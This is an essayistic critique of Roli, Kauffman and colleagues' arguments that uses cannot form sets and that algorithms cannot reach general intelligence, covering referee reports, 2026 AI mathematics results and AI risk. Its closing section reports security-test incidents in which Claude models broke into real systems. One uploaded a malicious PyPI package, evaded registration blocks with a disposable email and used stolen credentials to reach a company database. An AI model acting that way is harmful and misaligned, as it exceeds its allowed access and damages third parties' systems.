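Roli and Kauffman argue that nobody can prove that the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block, because nobody can make a definitive list of either object's uses. They conclude that the axiom of extensionality, which says that sets with the same members are equal, fails for uses, and that uses therefore cannot form sets.

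Kauffman and Roli next argue that numbers cannot be defined from the uses of objects. One way to define zero is as the set of all sets with no elements. They translate this as the set of all objects with exactly zero uses, and reject it. Numbers can also be defined by starting from a first number and repeatedly moving to its successor, but uses are unordered and so have no successors. Without numbers there are no equations, and therefore no laws of motion. They conclude that no mathematics based on sets can model how new adaptations arise, though they accept that it can model organisms that already exist.

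### What sets require

Most of these steps fail as they stand. Under extensionality, two sets are the same if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can find out. The set of whole numbers $n > 2$ for which $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers was always the empty set, though nobody could show this until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s. A set also doesn't need a list of its members. No program can list all the programs that run forever, yet mathematicians reason about the set of those programs without difficulty.

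The lack of order is no obstacle either, because sets have no order. The sets {hammer, saw} and {saw, hammer} are the same. Kauffman and Roli point out that the axiom of choice, another rule of set theory, is equivalent to the statement that every set can be well-ordered. But the ordering need not mean anything, and alphabetical order would do for any finite collection of named uses. As for zero, if no object is useless, then the set of useless objects is empty, and mathematicians usually start from the empty set when they build the numbers.

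The premise that one use of an object cannot be deduced from another is true but weaker than it looks, because few people would try to make that deduction. They would reason from the object's properties, and Kauffman and Roli agree in *What is consciousness?* that this can work. Someone who knows that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable can deduce that the block can break coconuts. The difficulty is knowing beforehand which properties will matter, and to which organism.

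In *A third transition in science?*, Kauffman and Roli describe their case as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration". They doubt that a formal proof is possible, because it would have to use set theory to show that set theory cannot be used. However, mathematicians do something close to this when they use Russell's paradox to show that there is no set of all sets. They suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. Kauffman and Roli derive no contradiction from supposing that uses form a set.

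### Uses that do not exist yet

Their best reply is that future uses do not yet exist, so they cannot be unknown members of a set. They compare uses to numbers in intuitionistic mathematics, where a real number can be a process that unfolds in time rather than a finished object. They write in *What is consciousness?* that half a million years before the swim bladder evolved, there was "no fact of the matter" about whether it would emerge, since the necessary mutations may have depended on quantum events that could have gone either way. If that is right, the comparison with Fermat's theorem fails, because the theorem's truth was settled before anyone proved it.

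This makes the argument stronger, but it now depends on a view of time. A philosopher who thinks the future is as real as the past can speak of the set of all uses that screwdrivers will ever have. If the future is open, a philosopher can still use a different set for each moment, containing the uses that exist by then. Undecided outcomes do not rule out sets either, since quantum mechanics, which Kauffman and Roli place within the Newtonian paradigm, describes such outcomes with sets of possible results. Kauffman and Roli therefore need the range of possible outcomes to be open, and not just the choice among them. But that is the claim that possibilities are unprestatable, which the appeal to set theory was supposed to establish.

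The claim still matters in practice, because anyone who assigns probabilities needs a list of what might happen, and Kauffman and Roli argue that no such list exists for new functions. Someone forecasting a chaotic system can at least estimate the error, but someone forecasting evolution may have left out the variable that turns out to matter. Kauffman and Roli go too far, however, in concluding that even approximate models are "simply not applicable". Biologists can predict that bacteria exposed to an antibiotic will often evolve resistance, without listing every mechanism that could produce it.

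### The referees' questions

*Entropy* published the referees' reports alongside the paper, and both referees recommended publication. One wanted the title changed to "The world is not a syntactic theorem". Syntactic systems manipulate symbols by rules, regardless of what the symbols mean, and the referee thought other kinds of mathematics, such as the category theory Rosen used, might work for living systems. Kauffman and Roli kept their title but added the word "syntactic" to the text and cited alternative approaches. The same referee asked why they wrote about Kantian wholes rather than autopoiesis, and they replied that autopoiesis alone does not define the function of a part.

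The other referee could not see how the protein calculation was relevant to set theory. Kauffman and Roli answered that they needed it to introduce Kantian wholes and functions. The referee also asked whether the limit concerned knowledge or reality, since the positions of all of an organism's molecules might in principle specify everything about it, even if nobody could work it out. Kauffman and Roli replied that the limit is ontological, meaning that it lies in reality, "because possibilities are ontological".

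The published paper is less clear on this point. Kauffman and Roli consider a similar objection, that evolution might be a path through some vast physical space, and reply that selection acts on whole organisms, so the whole explains the parts. That is a good reason for biologists to study whole organisms, but it does not show that a complete molecular description would leave out the swim bladder. The description might include the organ without the label. When they discuss Laplace's imagined intellect, which knows the position of every particle and can calculate the entire future, they write that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". A limit on human knowledge would not constrain a more capable reasoner. Only an ontological limit would, and that requires the future to be open in the way they describe.

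## The argument that algorithms cannot reach general intelligence

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman apply the idea of unprestatable uses to machines. The three declared that they contributed equally, so the views in it are joint ones. Roli and colleagues take general intelligence to include reasoning, learning, common sense, coping with ambiguity, creating new representations of knowledge and setting one's own goals. They accept that programs already reason and learn impressively. Their argument concerns the rest, and it runs roughly as follows:

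1. General intelligence requires an ability to find and exploit new affordances, such as a new use for a familiar object.
2. Affordances exist only for an agent with goals of its own.
3. Only a system that maintains itself, as a living cell does, has such goals.
4. An algorithm works deductively inside a predefined ontology, a fixed stock of objects, properties and operations.
5. AGI is therefore impossible "in the current algorithmic frame" of AI research.

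These premises contain two arguments. The first is that machines want nothing, so nothing can be useful to them. The second is that even a machine with a goal could not discover a new use, because its ontology would have no place for it. The paper calls the lack of wants the root of the problem, but most of its examples concern the ontology.

### Goals and memory

Wanting, in this sense, does not require consciousness or even a nervous system. A bacterium qualifies because it maintains itself, regulates its own boundary and selects among behaviours according to what is good or bad for it. AI textbooks define an agent more broadly, as anything that senses its environment and acts on it. Roli and colleagues object that the inputs of such a system entirely determine its outputs, though sometimes in intricate and probabilistic ways. They write that none of its actions come from the "historicity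 of internal organization".

A forum commenter who disputed the paper read this phrase as an obscure way of saying "memory", which language models have. Their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, preserve its effects, and their context window holds the conversation so far. The commenter is right about the sentence as written. Even the 20-node network in Roli's 2011 robot had memory in this sense, since it responded differently to the same light depending on whether someone had clapped.

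Roli and his co-authors could answer that they meant more than memory. An organism's present structure results from its own work to stay alive, whereas engineers set up the training that produces a model's weights. This difference is real, but it is less clear why it should matter for intelligence. Like machines, organisms start with goals they did not set, such as getting food. Perhaps such a goal still belongs to the organism because the organism's survival depends on it. Roli and his co-authors would then have to explain why only survival, and not a goal that a machine pursues persistently, can make an engine block useful.

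Roli and colleagues also consider whether any experiment could distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation. People readily see purpose where there is none. Douglas Hofstadter's example is a dot of red light in a San Francisco museum that seemed to dodge visitors' hands, though a simple feedback mechanism controlled it. Roli and colleagues reply that their account of organisms explains self-maintenance and self-repair as well as goal-directed behaviour. This is a good reason to regard bacteria as agents, but it does not help to judge a machine that behaves in every respect as if it had goals. Such a machine would have every ability an AGI needs and would fail to be one only because of where its goals came from.

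### The robot, the coconut and the engine block

Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to LEGO bricks. The bricks can form a vast number of structures, but only through the connections their designer gave them. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can join and reshape them in ways that no list of connections includes. They also argue that ordinary inference cannot enlarge an ontology. A program that sees many black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black must already have the categories "raven" and "black".

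Their main example is a robot whose goal is to open coconuts. Throwing them against a wall does not work, and the only tool available is an engine block that the robot uses as a paperweight. Moving about at random, the robot bumps into the block and registers that it is hard and sharp. It has no way to tell that this property will help and that "move to the left" will not. It may also need to combine several discoveries, none of which it can deduce from the others. It gets no sign of progress, because a coconut stays whole until something cracks it. Success would therefore be "blind luck". A programmer could supply the knowledge in advance, but they say the robot would not then have discovered a new affordance.

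The difficulty is real. If success takes four correct actions in a row, and the robot picks each at random from 20, it will need on average

$$20^4 = 160{,}000$$

attempts, and each further step multiplies the number by 20. But a slow search is not an impossible one, and prior knowledge can shorten it enormously. A robot that runs on a model of human writing would start with the information that hard edges break shells. Roli and his co-authors would say that it was only using its existing ontology. By that standard, someone who tries the engine block because stones crack nuts has discovered nothing either. Yet the paper credits people with this kind of improvisation, along with crows, chimpanzees and, in a limited form, bacteria.

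One objection is that deep-learning systems can learn correlations that nobody programmed into them, which looks like adding concepts to an ontology. Roli and colleagues reply that the algorithm and the training set-up still define the ontology implicitly, and that people choose the function the system maximises. This reply depends on what "implicitly" covers. If a camera's pixels and the rules for combining them implicitly contain every concept a network could learn, then the ontology is predefined but may well include "hard enough to crack a coconut". The human retina also has a fixed set of receptors, so having fixed inputs does not by itself distinguish machines from people.

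The premise that algorithms work deductively has a similar weakness, because a program can reach inductive conclusions by deductive steps. Each step in a weather program follows from its instructions, but the forecast may still be wrong because tomorrow's weather does not follow logically from today's measurements.

The closest thing to empirical support comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers try to make digital organisms evolve without limit. In a simulation called Avida, digital organisms began to exploit new food sources and even to live off one another. Roli and colleagues argue that they could do so only because the programmers had built in these possibilities from the start. They report that all such simulations eventually stop producing greater complexity, which they attribute to a lack of agency. The small size of the simulated worlds compared with the Earth would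 also explain this.

### Unpredictable but not unprestatable

AI systems often surprise the people who build them, and for some programs the only way to learn the output is to run them. In the 2022 paper, Roli and his colleagues reply that a surprising result may still follow strictly from the program and its inputs. Roli, Kauffman and the physicist Sauro Succi developed this point in *Frontiers in Physics* in July 2026, arguing that current AI systems, including large language models, are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable. They find unprestatable novelty in human art as well as in evolution.

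The 2026 claim is narrower than the 2022 claim, which was that nothing a Turing machine can run could reach AGI, because such programs lack goals. The 2026 claim concerns the kind of novelty that current systems produce, so it could be true of a machine that had goals or outperformed people at most tasks.

A language model's possible outputs are easy to specify. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary, so with $N$ tokens there are $N^T$ possible texts of length $T$. But human authors also choose from a finite number of strings of any given length, and a list of those strings leaves out what each text would mean or be good for. If the uses of proteins are unprestatable even though a rule can generate every sequence, the uses of a model's texts should be too, since those texts include working computer programs. Roli and his co-authors could reply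 that people find these uses and the model does not. That reply is weaker for AI agents, which can write a program, run it and build on the result.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), Franceschelli and Musolesi, who both have posts at Roli's university, reach a similar conclusion. They use Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field and transforming the field so that previously inconceivable ideas become possible. They argue that agents can combine and explore but not transform, because even the tools an agent writes for itself come from a model of existing human language. They admit that testing for transformation may be impossible, but suggest that the most likely evidence would be a paradigm-changing result, such as an agent deriving a novel non-Euclidean geometry.

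*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) defines "prestatable" mathematically, starting from a fixed set of microscopic states. A macroscopic variable, such as temperature, divides these states into groups that share the same value. A finite set can be divided in only finitely many ways (15 for four states), so in principle someone could list every variable that might ever matter. A finite deterministic system, such as a Boolean network, eventually repeats itself, so a long enough search would show which variables do matter. Every finite system with known deterministic rules is therefore prestatable in principle, though the search might take far too long in practice.

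Infinite systems can be different. Palessandro's main example has one visible bit, $g_0$, and an endless row of hidden bits, $g_1, g_2, g_3, \dots$ At each step, a controller may copy a hidden bit into the visible one. Someone predicting the visible bit needs to know $g_n$ only if the controller will copy it at some point. The controller also runs an endless numbered list of computer programs, a step at a time, and gives each program its own number as input. It copies $g_n$ when it finds that program $n$ has stopped. So

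$$g_n \text{ will matter} \iff \text{program } n \text{ eventually stops}.$$

This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. All the variables that could matter are known, and a computer can calculate each step, but no general method can determine which variables will matter.

The preprint cites Roli's 2026 paper without discussing language models, but its example complicates the claim about them. The unprestatable system in Palessandro's example runs an algorithm, so a process can be algorithmic without being prestatable. Real computers have finite memory, so they count as prestatable, but so would an organism if it had finitely many physical states and followed deterministic rules. Roli and his co-authors could object that Palessandro assumes a fixed set of microscopic states and a complete list of candidate variables, and that evolution has no such list. The disagreement would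 then be about whether the future is open, and facts about language models cannot settle that question.

### The mathematics of 2026

In their 2022 paper, Roli and colleagues argued that even mathematical discovery is not entirely algorithmic, a claim specific enough for later events to test. They cited Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving to the next dark room. Each move to a new room, they wrote, is an insight, and "the insight itself is not algorithmic". They used the same image for the coconut robot, which has no way to determine whether it is getting closer to its goal.

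AI systems have since solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list the results of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers the next day.

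Alpöge contributed some of the insight himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An earlier result owed less to human guidance. In August, an unreleased version of Claude made a major advance on the distribution of primes, which Anthropic described as the unintended by-product of a request. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

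A defender of the 2022 paper could answer that axioms and rules of inference settle in advance what counts as a proof, so a machine that finds one has searched a predefined formal space, however large. The neuroscientist Tony Zador offers some support for this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, where he reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much deeper than a person could.

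This answer preserves the 2026 claim that AI systems are not unprestatable, but it gives up much of the 2022 argument. Wiles's proof belongs to a formal space too, so its discovery no longer shows that mathematicians do something algorithms cannot. More importantly, no computer could find a proof of 17 million lines by trying strings of symbols blindly. The search had to favour promising approaches long before any of them was complete, which the 2022 paper held that the coconut robot could not do. Alpöge did part of that steering, but he says Claude was well ahead of him by the end.

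Another possible defence of the 2022 paper is that finding a proof differs from understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs do not. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This matters a great deal for mathematics, which aims at understanding as well as answers. But anyone who makes this defence concedes that a machine can help to settle the most famous question in the field without the insight that Roli and his co-authors thought discovery required.

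Mathematicians had posed these problems long before, which fits the view that machines do not set their own goals. The August result is a partial exception, because Claude found something nobody had asked for and then offered to write it up as a paper.

### Risk without wanting

Roli and colleagues also drew conclusions about the dangers of AI. They called fears of AGI as an existential threat "greatly exaggerated", because a machine that wants nothing will not want to replace people. They did not consider AI harmless, and they described regulation as urgent. The true danger, in their view, is that narrow algorithms are changing society and weakening people's control over their own lives. What will probably kill us, they wrote, is "not Skynet, but Facebook". (Skynet is the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.)

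The reassurance applies only to machines that run algorithms. Roli and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection that future technology may overcome the limit, and they suggest that robots made from biological cells might do it. Roli's later work on chemical controllers explores a related approach. But Roli and colleagues are apprehensive about where this could lead. They write that an AGI that chose its own goals would "by definition" not be aligned with human interests, and that people might be unable to control it. "By definition" is too strong, since people choose their own goals and often care about one another's interests, but the concern about control does not depend on that claim.

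Their case for playing down existential risk is incomplete, because a machine can do harm while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

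In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and it first tried to pay for a phone number to get one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

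Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

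The incidents are therefore compatible with the view that machines want nothing of their own, but they show that this provides little safety. They also bear on the coconut robot, because Mythos 5 found its own way round an obstacle. Roli and his co-authors might deny that this was a new affordance, since the model had presumably learned about disposable email services in training, but the method worked. The damage was far from catastrophic, so the incidents do not show that AI threatens humanity's existence. But a far more capable system could pursue an assigned task just as recklessly, so a machine's lack of wants is a poor reason to dismiss the possibility.
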